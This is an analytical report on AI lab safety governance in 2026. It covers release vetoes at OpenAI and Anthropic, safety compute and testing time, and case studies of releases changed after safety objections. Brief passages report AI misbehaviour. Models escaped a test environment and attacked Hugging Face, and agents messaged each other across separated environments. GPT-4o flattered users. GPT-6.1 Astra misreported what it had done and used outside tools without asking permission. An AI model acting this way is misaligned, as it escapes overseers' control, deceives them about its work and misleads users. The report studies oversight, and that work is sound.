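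The committee's independence is less secure. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Every other director of the nonprofit was also a director of the company in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, must be off the company's board within a year. Less than two months before that deadline, OpenAI had not named the second director.

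The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that it has its own staff. OpenAI hasn't published the contract that sets out the committee's approval right, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as "safety and security".

OpenAI's safety staff have no guaranteed way to reach the board committee, which has a veto. Neither the framework nor the agreement with California gives the advisory group a right to appeal to the committee when the chief executive rejects its advice. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, but it has to know that there is something to ask about. Employees can report suspected violations of the framework, but the chief executive doesn't violate it by rejecting an adviser's warning.

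OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated 28 May 2026, explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level unless the company adds enough safeguards. Breaking this commitment can bring penalties under California law. But for details of who decides on deployment, it refers readers to the appendix of the older *Preparedness Framework*, under which the chief executive can still accept any remaining risk. OpenAI was still using the older framework on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* applied it to a model called Astra.

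In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the advisory group. The group would then have a veto, but the person it was refusing would still appoint its members to one-year terms. A right of appeal to Kolter's committee might achieve more, and OpenAI would probably accept it more readily.

### Anthropic's officer and its Trust

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It provides for a Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member whose duties include "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions". Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive and the officer make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting release plans.

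This is at least a right to sign off. It would be a veto if the officer could block a release that the chief executive wanted, but the policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two. The policy also doesn't specify who appoints the officer or who can dismiss them. An officer would be in a much stronger position if only the board could dismiss them than if the chief executive could, and the published text allows either arrangement.

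Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the better-known safeguard because it can generally elect a majority of the company's board. In ordinary cases, however, it only has a right to be informed about a release. The chief executive and the officer approve the Risk Report, then share it and their decision with the board and the Trust. The Trust could respond by electing different directors, but this would be slow when a launch is only a week away.

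The Trust and the board have a stronger right when marginal risk plays "a major role" in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, because both must then explicitly approve the report. Marginal risk is the argument that a company's own model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose much the same risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the same approval requirement in an earlier version of the policy.

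I think the placing of this check is sensible

Even a critic of Anthropic might say that a lab under competitive pressure will find the marginal-risk argument, that its own release adds little to the overall risk, very tempting. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards on similar grounds if it publicly admits doing so, judges that overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than its rival. It doesn't require a board vote.

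The weak point in Anthropic's rule is the phrase "a major role". Someone has to decide whether marginal risk played a major role, and the officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation". The officer, one of the two people whose decision the board would review, may therefore decide whether the board gets a vote. The directors receive the report anyway and could object, but only after the two executives have approved it.

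Anthropic's staff have a better route to the board than OpenAI's, at least on paper. When the chief executive and the officer send their decision to the board and the Trust, they must include the internal feedback on the Risk Report. A researcher who thinks the report understates a danger can write that in the feedback, and the directors will receive it even if both executives disagree, so the researcher doesn't have to bypass them. At least 200 employees also see the full report without redactions. Staff still have no right of appeal, because nobody has to wait for the directors to read the feedback.

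Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, so a reader should check the version number before relying on these rules.

### A right to refuse needs a standard

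An officer with the power to refuse a release also needs grounds for refusing. A rule that forbids release without a particular safeguard can provide them. Without such a rule, the officer has to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits, and the chief executive and everyone else involved in the decision can disagree in good faith.

Anthropic has moved towards the second kind of judgement. Earlier versions of its policy committed the company to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. In the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic says it can't commit unilaterally to its recommendations for the whole industry, because a careful company might fall behind while less careful ones set the pace. It promises to delay in some situations, for example when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and can't yet make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk.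 Otherwise, it must explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits justify the risks. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to reverse this change.

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update its rules before any model reached "Critical" capability, its highest level. Astra reached that level in cybersecurity in 2026, and Not For Private Gain criticized OpenAI for still not having updated the framework and for improvising the safeguards. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework. Until it did, the advisory group had to judge whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient without a published standard for Critical models.

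### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The Future of Life Institute's index offers an outside assessment of the other three labs, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its reviewers found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and recommended that the company appoint an executive risk officer. Google DeepMind has a substantial safety team by any count, so a shortage of staff doesn't explain why this is unclear.

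It is less clear who can stop a release at Meta. The institute's recommendations to the company concern measurable thresholds, audits of its safety framework and protection for whistleblowers, and don't identify anyone with that power. An appeal to Meta's board would also face an unusual obstacle, because Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, is also the controlling shareholder and can replace the directors.

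xAI has risk thresholds, but the reviewers found no procedure that connected crossing one to a decision about deployment. A safety team could therefore detect a breach and report it promptly without prompting any decision about whether to deploy the model.

| Lab | Main safety post or body among staff | Its right over an ordinary release | Check above management |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Consultation, which the leadership can skip | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has a veto |
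| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Sign-off, possibly a veto | Board and Trust receive the decision afterwards; both must approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Google DeepMind | Unclear | No confirmed veto | Unclear |
| Meta | Unclear | Unclear | A board whose members the chief executive can replace |
| xAI | No meaningful safety team found | None found | None found |

Any company's board can in principle order its executives to hold back a product, so the last column shows whether anyone has to ask the board, or at least tell it, before or after a release.

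Anthropic gives a member of staff more power to stop a release than OpenAI does, but OpenAI gives more to a committee of directors, so which company ranks higher depends on the column. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability and OpenAI a C, but these grades are a poor guide to who can stop a release because three of the four indicators behind them concern whistleblowing.

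### Unused vetoes and effective advice

In the earlier arithmetic, *s* was the chance that management holds back a release when staff have detected a serious problem and failed to fix it. Let *o* be the chance that the safety body objects to the release, and *a* the chance that the chief executive accepts the objection. If the body can only advise, then *s* = *o* × *a*, but if it has a veto, then *s* = *o*.

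People may object less often when they hold a veto than when they only give advice. If they objected equally often, a veto would always be at least as good as advice. An adviser who objects adds one consideration to a discussion, whereas someone who vetoes a launch takes responsibility for the lost revenue, disappoints colleagues who have worked on the model for months, and may be wrong. If the chief executive also decides whether to reappoint them, they have good reason to use the veto only to prevent a catastrophe.

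Suppose advisers object to 90% of serious unfixed problems and the chief executive accepts 70% of their objections. Then *s*, the share of these problems that stop a release, is 63%. If people with a veto are willing to use it for only 40% of such problems, *s* is 40%, and the right to advise protects the public better than the stronger right to veto.

The trouble with relying on advice is that chief executives change, and so do their circumstances. If the next one accepts only 20% of objections, *s* falls from 63% to 18%. Now suppose that the advisers can appeal, and that half of the objections the chief executive rejects lead the board to hold the release. The formula becomes

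*s* = *o* × (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *r*),

where *r* is that chance of one half. Under the receptive chief executive *s* is about 77%, and under the unreceptive one it is 54%. The appeal adds 14 percentage points in good times and 36 in bad times, which is a strong reason to create it while the chief executive is still receptive.

OpenAI's conduct in September 2026 suggests that advice can be enough to hold back a release. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the company delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns its researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She explained that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorized behaviour.

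The circumstances made it easier for OpenAI to take the advice. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was already calling for the industry to slow down, and the company had paused the training of its most advanced models the week before. Technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, under pressure over the misuse of their models. The same advice might have had less effect if a rival had just launched a better model and nobody in government was asking questions. Associated Press doesn't identify who made the decision, so the board's committee may have been involved.

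Kolter's testimony in the court case between Elon Musk and Altman gives some evidence of how OpenAI's committee uses its veto. According to Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had "formally requested a delay" twice, and that on many other occasions its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed a model. He said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

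This is better evidence than a charter, since it shows that the committee has done something. But Kolter was describing his own committee, and the coalition notes that the public doesn't know when or why it intervened. Executives may not have resisted because they respect the committee, or because it asked only for delays they could easily accept. His remark about data is perhaps the most informative, because it shows that directors can slow a release by asking questions, without the confrontation of a formal veto.

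The number of refusals alone doesn't show whether a committee's veto affects releases. If engineers expect the committee to refuse a model with a known flaw, they will fix the flaw before the review, and the committee will have nothing to refuse. A veto also goes unused when nobody expects the committee to refuse. An outsider who sees no refusals in two years can't tell which is happening without knowing what changed before each review.

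### Inside research or outside it

People who agree that safety staff need influence still disagree about where to put them. The dispute became public in August 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and spread the work across existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

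The argument for a separate team is that people object more freely when the person whose launch is at stake doesn't set their pay. Banks whose risk officers reported to the board did better in the crisis, which is consistent with this, though the finding rests on very few banks. TNW adds that a named team is easier to hold to account. If a dangerous model gets out, regulators, reporters and the company's own staff know whose judgement to question. When responsibility lies with several senior people in different teams, each may assume that another understood the whole situation.

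The case for putting safety staff inside research teams is that they see odd results while engineers can still change the training, and they know whom to ask about them. A separate team that receives the finished model two weeks before launch may be able to do little except approve or refuse it. TNW also warns that a central risk team can become a place where colleagues file warnings instead of acting on them.

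These arguments concern different parts of safety capacity. Closeness to research mainly raises the chances of detecting a problem (*d*) and fixing it (*f*), while independence mainly raises the chance that management holds the release for a detected problem that isn't fixed (*s*). In an invented example, safety staff inside research detect 80% of serious problems and fix 70% of those, and management holds the release for 20% of the detected problems left unfixed. The lab prevents about 61% of serious problems from reaching the public. With a separate team that detects 60% and gets 40% of those fixed, and management that holds the release for 70% of the detected problems left unfixed, the lab prevents about 49%.

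On those figures, the lab should put its safety staff inside research. But for problems that nobody knows how to fix before launch, where *f* is zero, the integrated staff keep 16% from the public and the separate team keeps 42%. If the most dangerous flaws are also the hardest to repair, as seems likely for a model that deceives its testers, integrating the staff can prevent more problems overall but fewer disasters.

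A lab can combine arrangements by putting testers inside research and giving the final decision to people outside it, provided the testers can report to those people directly. If the lab in the example had the higher figure for each of the three chances, it would stop about 73% of serious problems from reaching the public. This is optimistic, because researchers may stop telling things to testers who bypass their managers.

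OpenAI's worst known incident of 2026 shows that noticing warning signs early isn't enough to prevent harm. In July the company disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain recounts that an OpenAI team had noticed as early as May that agents in supposedly separate environments were exchanging messages, but didn't understand the significance. On 27 June, staff responding to suspicious activity linked it to the company's own evaluation and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".

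Supporters of a separate team could argue that someone with no stake in the evaluation would have stopped it, while supporters of integration could reply that an outsider wouldn't have known about the messages. The public account doesn't settle this, partly because it doesn't make clear whether the people who gave the advice were safety staff or whom they reported to.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the company's response, a new rule for its most serious monitoring alerts. The system pages the safety, security and research teams, and if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. Responders would now need a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas in June they had needed a reason to stop it.

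The rule covers training and testing, not the decision to release a model. OpenAI "expects" the teams to pause but doesn't say what happens if a senior researcher tells them to wait. Still, the rule gives a junior employee on a night shift a clearer instruction to stop than the *Preparedness Framework* gives the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's leadership can release a model before the advisory group has reached a view.

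## Budget, computing power and time for testing

Even a safety team that can veto a release has to find the problems that would justify a veto. Besides people, this requires compute (the computing power available for training, testing or research), access to the newest model, and enough days before the launch. Managers outside the team usually control all three. A lab can therefore leave a large safety team unable to do its job without dismissing anyone.

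Testing uses a lot of compute because a single attempt shows little about what a model can do. Testers checking whether a model can break into a computer network let it try hundreds of times with different tools and instructions, since an attack that works once in fifty attempts is still dangerous. Those attempts run on chips that could otherwise train the next model or serve customers. Testers also need access to the latest version of the model, because a test of last month's version may miss what the final round of training added.

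### The scarcest input

Suppose a lab's 18 testers can prepare and interpret 36 separate tests of a new model. Their compute is enough for 30. The final version reaches them ten days before the launch, and the secure system they work on can complete two tests a day, so time allows 20. If no input can stand in for another, the number of tests they complete is

*Q* = min(*S*, *C*, *T*),

where *S*, *C* and *T* are the numbers that staff, compute and time allow. The lab completes 20 tests. If it doubles its staff, *S* rises from 36 to 72 and the lab still completes 20. Doubling the days would raise the total to 30, at which point compute runs out. Only after the lab had doubled both the days and the compute would it complete 36 tests, and only then would another hire make any difference. If a rival's announcement brought the launch forward by five days instead, the total would fall to ten, whatever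 the size of the team.

This is too strict, because the inputs can partly replace one another. Experienced testers save compute by choosing the tests most likely to reveal something. Extra compute saves days if the lab can run more tests side by side, and testers can gain time by starting on an unfinished version. A simple formula that allows some substitution is the harmonic mean:

*Q* = 3 / (1/*S* + 1/*C* + 1/*T*).

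With the same figures, the lab now completes 27 tests. Doubling the staff raises this to about 31 and doubling the days raises it to about 35, so hiring helps, but less than giving the existing team more time. Quadrupling the staff would raise the total only to 33, and no number of testers could raise it above 36.

Nobody knows the right formula for a real lab's safety capacity, and it surely differs between kinds of work. People who write rules for acceptable use need little besides colleagues to debate them with, so headcount is a fair guide to how much of that work a lab can do. It is a much worse guide to alignment research, which also depends on computing power because a single experiment may involve training several models.

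### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with the team, it never received anything close to that.

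OpenAI's managers set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team of about 25 published a paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. If that is right, adding another 25 researchers would mainly have divided the same computing power among more people.

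Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive and then stopped working at the company. His absence left the team without anyone who had enough standing to win an argument about compute. Another source said the problem had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, the team's compute budget depended heavily on Sutskever's relations with his colleagues, which an outsider could not have learned from a staff list.

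Leike spoke under his own name, but Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their shares in the company. OODA Loop published a similar account from a member of the team, who may also have been one of Kahn's sources. A later investigation by *The New Yorker* put the team's share at 1–2% of compute, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

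OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model", with more emphasis on testing models under development. That summer, after closing the team, OpenAI told American senators that its promise had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still keeping that promise. This claim is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the team and the compute together, but it is also hard to refute, because a broad enough definition of safety work could probably include 20% of any lab's compute.

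The promise was vague even on the narrower reading. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. If it meant the last of these, a team with 1–2% of the compute was getting its promised share when OpenAI closed it.

Because the pledge covered only compute "secured to date", OpenAI could have kept it while safety's share of the company's compute fell. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in July 2023, it would have owed safety research 20 units, or five a year for four years. If the company used 25 units in the first year and then doubled its use every year, those five units would make up 20% of its compute in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and 2.5% in the fourth.

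### Days before a launch

In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the testers finished. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for tests that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, a 2025 model. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, which implies that computing power had replaced some of the testing time.

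Testers can plausibly run many tests faster without getting worse results. A fixed set of 5,000 questions that took a month to mark by hand may take an afternoon to mark with a model. But someone who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that some of its dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into the work. More chips can speed up an existing test, but testers who don't yet know what they are looking for have to try things, notice something odd and think of a new test. A short deadline cuts off that kind of work first.

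A short deadline could greatly reduce a team's chance of finding a danger. Suppose a team takes 60 days on average to find a danger, with the same chance of finding it each day. It has a 95% chance of finding it in six months, but only 11% in one week. To have a 95% chance in one week, the team would have to do about 26 times as much useful work each day. More staff could do some of that work, and AI agents might do a lot of it, but a modest rise in headcount would not be enough.

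Government review can also give a lab more time for testing. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) describes a White House framework that would give federal officials up to 30 days to examine certain advanced models before wider release. The lab's own testers could keep working during the review, and in the example above, a full 30 days would give them a 39% chance of finding the danger. However, the review may be shorter, and it adds no testing time if the lab finishes its model a month earlier to allow for it and keeps the rest of its schedule the same.

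The government's review also comes before wider release, by which time employees may have been using the model for weeks. In its Summer 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after". Testers may have no time to work before a lab decides to deploy a model internally. A lab could truthfully report six weeks of testing before a public launch even if its staff and agents had used the model throughout that period.

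None of these accounts gives a series of testing times measured the same way across releases. A newspaper that reports "less than a week" may count from the day an outside tester received access, while a company may count from its first tests of an unfinished version. OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 shows that a launch date can still change, but not how long testers normally have when nobody objects.

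### What labs disclose about safety spending

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work, Soni (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI systems. A figure of this kind from OpenAI would have settled the argument about its promise.

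Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% are not directly comparable because they are shares of different totals. OpenAI promised a share of all the compute it had secured by a certain date, while Anthropic reported a share of its research compute, which presumably excludes the chips that serve customers. If research used half of Anthropic's compute, the safety share of the total would be 3%.

Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. This rule probably lowers the safety share, though Anthropic's own staff decide which projects fall under it. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the figures, includes the company's caveat that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so the percentage doesn't measure its total effort on safety. The caveat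 is correct, so a low share is weak evidence of neglect. A share that fell steadily over several years would be stronger evidence.

The sample covers only 13 to 20 July. If Anthropic started a large training run that week, safety's share of computing power would have dropped even though the safety staff had as many chips as the week before. Publishing the number of chip-hours would help readers spot this, but it would also reveal a good deal about the company's plans to rivals.

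Compute is easier to audit than most of what a safety team does. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chips leave records of what ran on them and for how long. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators from several organizations monitor such figures from inside the company.

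Under one of these arrangements, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore can't retrace METR's reasoning and have to trust its judgement, though that is much better than having to trust Anthropic's.

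In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that every frontier company regularly report how it divides its compute between AI research, safety research and outside customers, and that third parties audit the reports. Lifland wants this mainly as a step towards slowing AI development, but the reports would also show how much compute each safety team had.

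The auditors would need a rule for telling the categories apart, because much AI research could go in either. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also helps it sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count a harmless activity as capability work than miss real capability work that has been given another label. They assume that companies will relabel projects once a limit depends on the label. Anthropic's 6% comes from a time when hardly anything depended on it, so it may be less distorted by relabelling than later figures.

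Money is even harder to trace than compute. Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus is the most detailed public account of its finances. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a writer who follows the industry, puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. One per cent of that would be $8 billion, so even a small safety share could be a very large sum. Mowshowitz also thinks the company used the prospectus to play down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. Investors, for whom a prospectus is written, may dislike such costs, whereas a company talking to legislators has an incentive to emphasise them, so the same spending could be made to look small to investors and generous to legislators.

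A lab's outside giving is separate from its own testing resources, though companies and their critics often mention the two together. In OpenAI's October 2025 reorganization, its controlling nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, committed $25 billion to health and to what it calls AI resilience. Some of that money may fund excellent safety research at universities and elsewhere, but it doesn't give OpenAI's own testers more time with a model or more chips to run it on, unless the grant recipients build something the testers can use. The Future of Life Institute sensibly treats a company's technical safety research and its support for outside safety research as separate indicators.

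### When AI systems do the research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which changes what a headcount measures. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. As 吕 (2026) explains in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, "led" means that a person sets the broad goal, Claude does most of the work from beginning to end, and people supervise, check the result and make the final decision.

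In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, nine AI agents worked on an open-ended safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, they recovered 97% of the performance gap the project set out to close, while two human researchers recovered 23% in a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, which is probably less than a frontier lab pays one safety researcher for a month.

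The comparison makes the agents look a little better than they were. Two people working normal hours for a week put in about 80 hours, so they gained roughly 0.29 percentage points an hour, against the agents' 0.12. The last part of a gap is usually the hardest to close, which may account for some of the difference. But the agents' slower hourly progress matters less when a lab can buy more hours. Nine agents working round the clock get through 800 hours in under four days, and a lab with spare chips could run ninety agents at once.

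A small safety team with ample compute may produce more than a large one without it. Anthropic surveyed 130 of its employees in March 2026, and their median estimate was that the company's Mythos Preview model increased their output fourfold, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. At that rate, 20 safety researchers would do the work of 80. They would produce more than a rival team of 60 with no compute to spare for agents, even though the rival's headcount is three times as large. Anthropic believes the true gain is somewhat below fourfold, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, but a threefold gain would be enough for the smaller team to match the larger one.

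Headcount ranks labs in the wrong order because some give their safety staff much more compute than others. The ranking would still be right if every lab's researchers became more productive by the same factor. As research becomes automated, compute, which outsiders can't see, matters more relative to the headcount they can.

Automation has so far helped more with some parts of the work than with others. The April experiment had a numerical score, so the agents could tell whether they were making progress. There is no such score for whether a model is deceiving its testers, or for which of twenty possible dangers to work on next month. OpenAI announced in early September that it had built an automated research intern, but 吕 reports that the intern was still weakest at deciding what to do and needed frequent human help on tasks longer than four hours. Claude is improving at such choices. When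 Anthropic compared Claude's suggested next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects, Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web. Human judgement seems to be the scarce input now, but it would be risky to predict that it will remain so for long.

The same agents also speed up the work that safety staff have to check. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August. If agents shorten the interval between new models from six months to three, a safety team must double its output to test each model as thoroughly as before. According to 吕, monitoring software flags about 100,000 conversations a week, and further automatic filtering leaves about 50 for a human reviewer, or one in 2,000. Doubling the number of reviewers would raise that to only one in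 1,000, so the value of the human review depends almost entirely on whether the filter picks the right conversations.

Final approval is harder to scale up. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If agents produce four times as many findings before a launch, those two people have four times as much to read in the same number of days, unless a model summarizes the findings for them.

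## Finding releases that safety staff changed

A safety team with enough staff, computing power and time may still never change a launch. The most direct evidence that a team influences launches is a release that changed because someone on the team objected. A few possible cases are public, mostly from OpenAI and Anthropic, and recording the same facts about each makes them easier to compare.

### Coding a case

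The record for each release needs six entries:

- the concern, as specifically as the sources allow
- who raised it, and whether that person worked on safety
- when they raised it, and when the company decided
- who made the decision
- what changed, compared with the company's earlier plan
- what the change cost the company

The entry for what changed needs evidence of the earlier plan, such as a launch date or a rollout already under way, because a company that announces it is withholding a model it never meant to sell has changed nothing. An entry should stay blank if the sources don't answer its question. Companies usually write "we decided", which doesn't show whether the safety team made the decision.

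The outcome is then classified as one of five types: the company overruled the objection, fixed the problem, restricted access, delayed the release or abandoned it. A case is good evidence of influence if the objection came before the decision, the people deciding knew about it, and nothing else explains the change equally well. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because lawyers, government officials and a shortage of computing power can all delay a release, and a company may prefer to describe any of these delays as caution.

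### GPT-4o: testers overruled

In April 2025 ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI updated every few months. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that went wrong. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late on 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

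Some expert testers had reported before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, as did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI considered holding the update back on the testers' impressions alone, but decided to launch it and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The order of events is unusually clear. The testers raised their concern before the decision, and whoever made it knew what they had said. But the concern was vague. No hands-on tester had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. It would help to know how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If each had seemed slightly off to someone, ignoring that feeling was more reasonable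 than it looks in hindsight.

The testers weren't necessarily safety staff either. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination mainly to track progress. Other researchers at the company were already studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work wasn't part of the release process. A safety headcount would have included these researchers, but hiring more of them would not have changed the launch.

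The rollback is weak evidence of the testers' influence, because by then OpenAI had two days of usage data and complaints. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first note on the episode, says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. Delaying the update by two weeks would have done little harm compared with exposing that many people to it.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. Outsiders can check that promise against later releases.

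### GPT-6.1 Astra: a model abandoned

OpenAI appears to have acted on that promise in September 2026, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported for *The Wall Street Journal* that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing and that the company had been aiming for an October launch. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and worse about asking permission before continuing tasks, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

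GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier models at writing and at finishing hard tasks alone, so OpenAI gave up some capability when it stopped the launch in September 2026. It did so partly because of deception, which it had only tracked in April 2025.

This is the best-documented case of influence among the six here, because researchers raised a specific concern before a planned launch. The sources don't identify who made the decision, and they disagree about the outcome. Associated Press called it a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release and would work on the safety of future models instead. Zeff's account fits later events better, since the next Astra model OpenAI released was GPT-6.2. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, between two and seven weeks after the planned launch.

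Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably did only modest harm to OpenAI's business. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, notes that OpenAI had launched its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, less than four weeks earlier. OpenAI might have found it harder to hold back a new model if its current one had been a year old and losing customers. The government was also watching the company closely that week, which may have made OpenAI more likely to follow the researchers' advice.

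### Mythos: access restricted

Anthropic explains in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview why it restricted the model. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and for the first time the company spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before employees could use it widely, which they began doing on 24 February 2026. Testing then showed that Mythos could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In April Anthropic released it only to a small group of partners, to help them strengthen their defences.

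The concern is well documented, but the system card doesn't identify who proposed or approved the restriction. According to a footnote, the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". This makes the restriction more impressive in one way, because the policy didn't force Anthropic to give up sales. It also means that the officer's formal power under the policy may have played no part. No earlier plan to sell Mythos widely is public, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic's plans changed.

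Lee (2026), in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, described sceptics who suspected a commercial reason and wondered whether Anthropic simply lacked the computing capacity to serve more customers. Anthropic had said its motive was purely safety, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) said that "compute is not a constraint". The company would have had reason to say this even if compute was a constraint. Anthropic also reported that its staff used Mythos heavily for coding and generating data. That shows it was willing to run the model at scale, but this use could equally have left fewer chips for customers.

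By the end of April, the government was also restricting access. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that about 50 organizations had access and that the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to add roughly 70 companies. Officials were worried about security and believed that Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. The April release and the blocked expansion need separate records, because coding them as one decision would credit Anthropic's safety staff with limits that Anthropic was by then trying to loosen.

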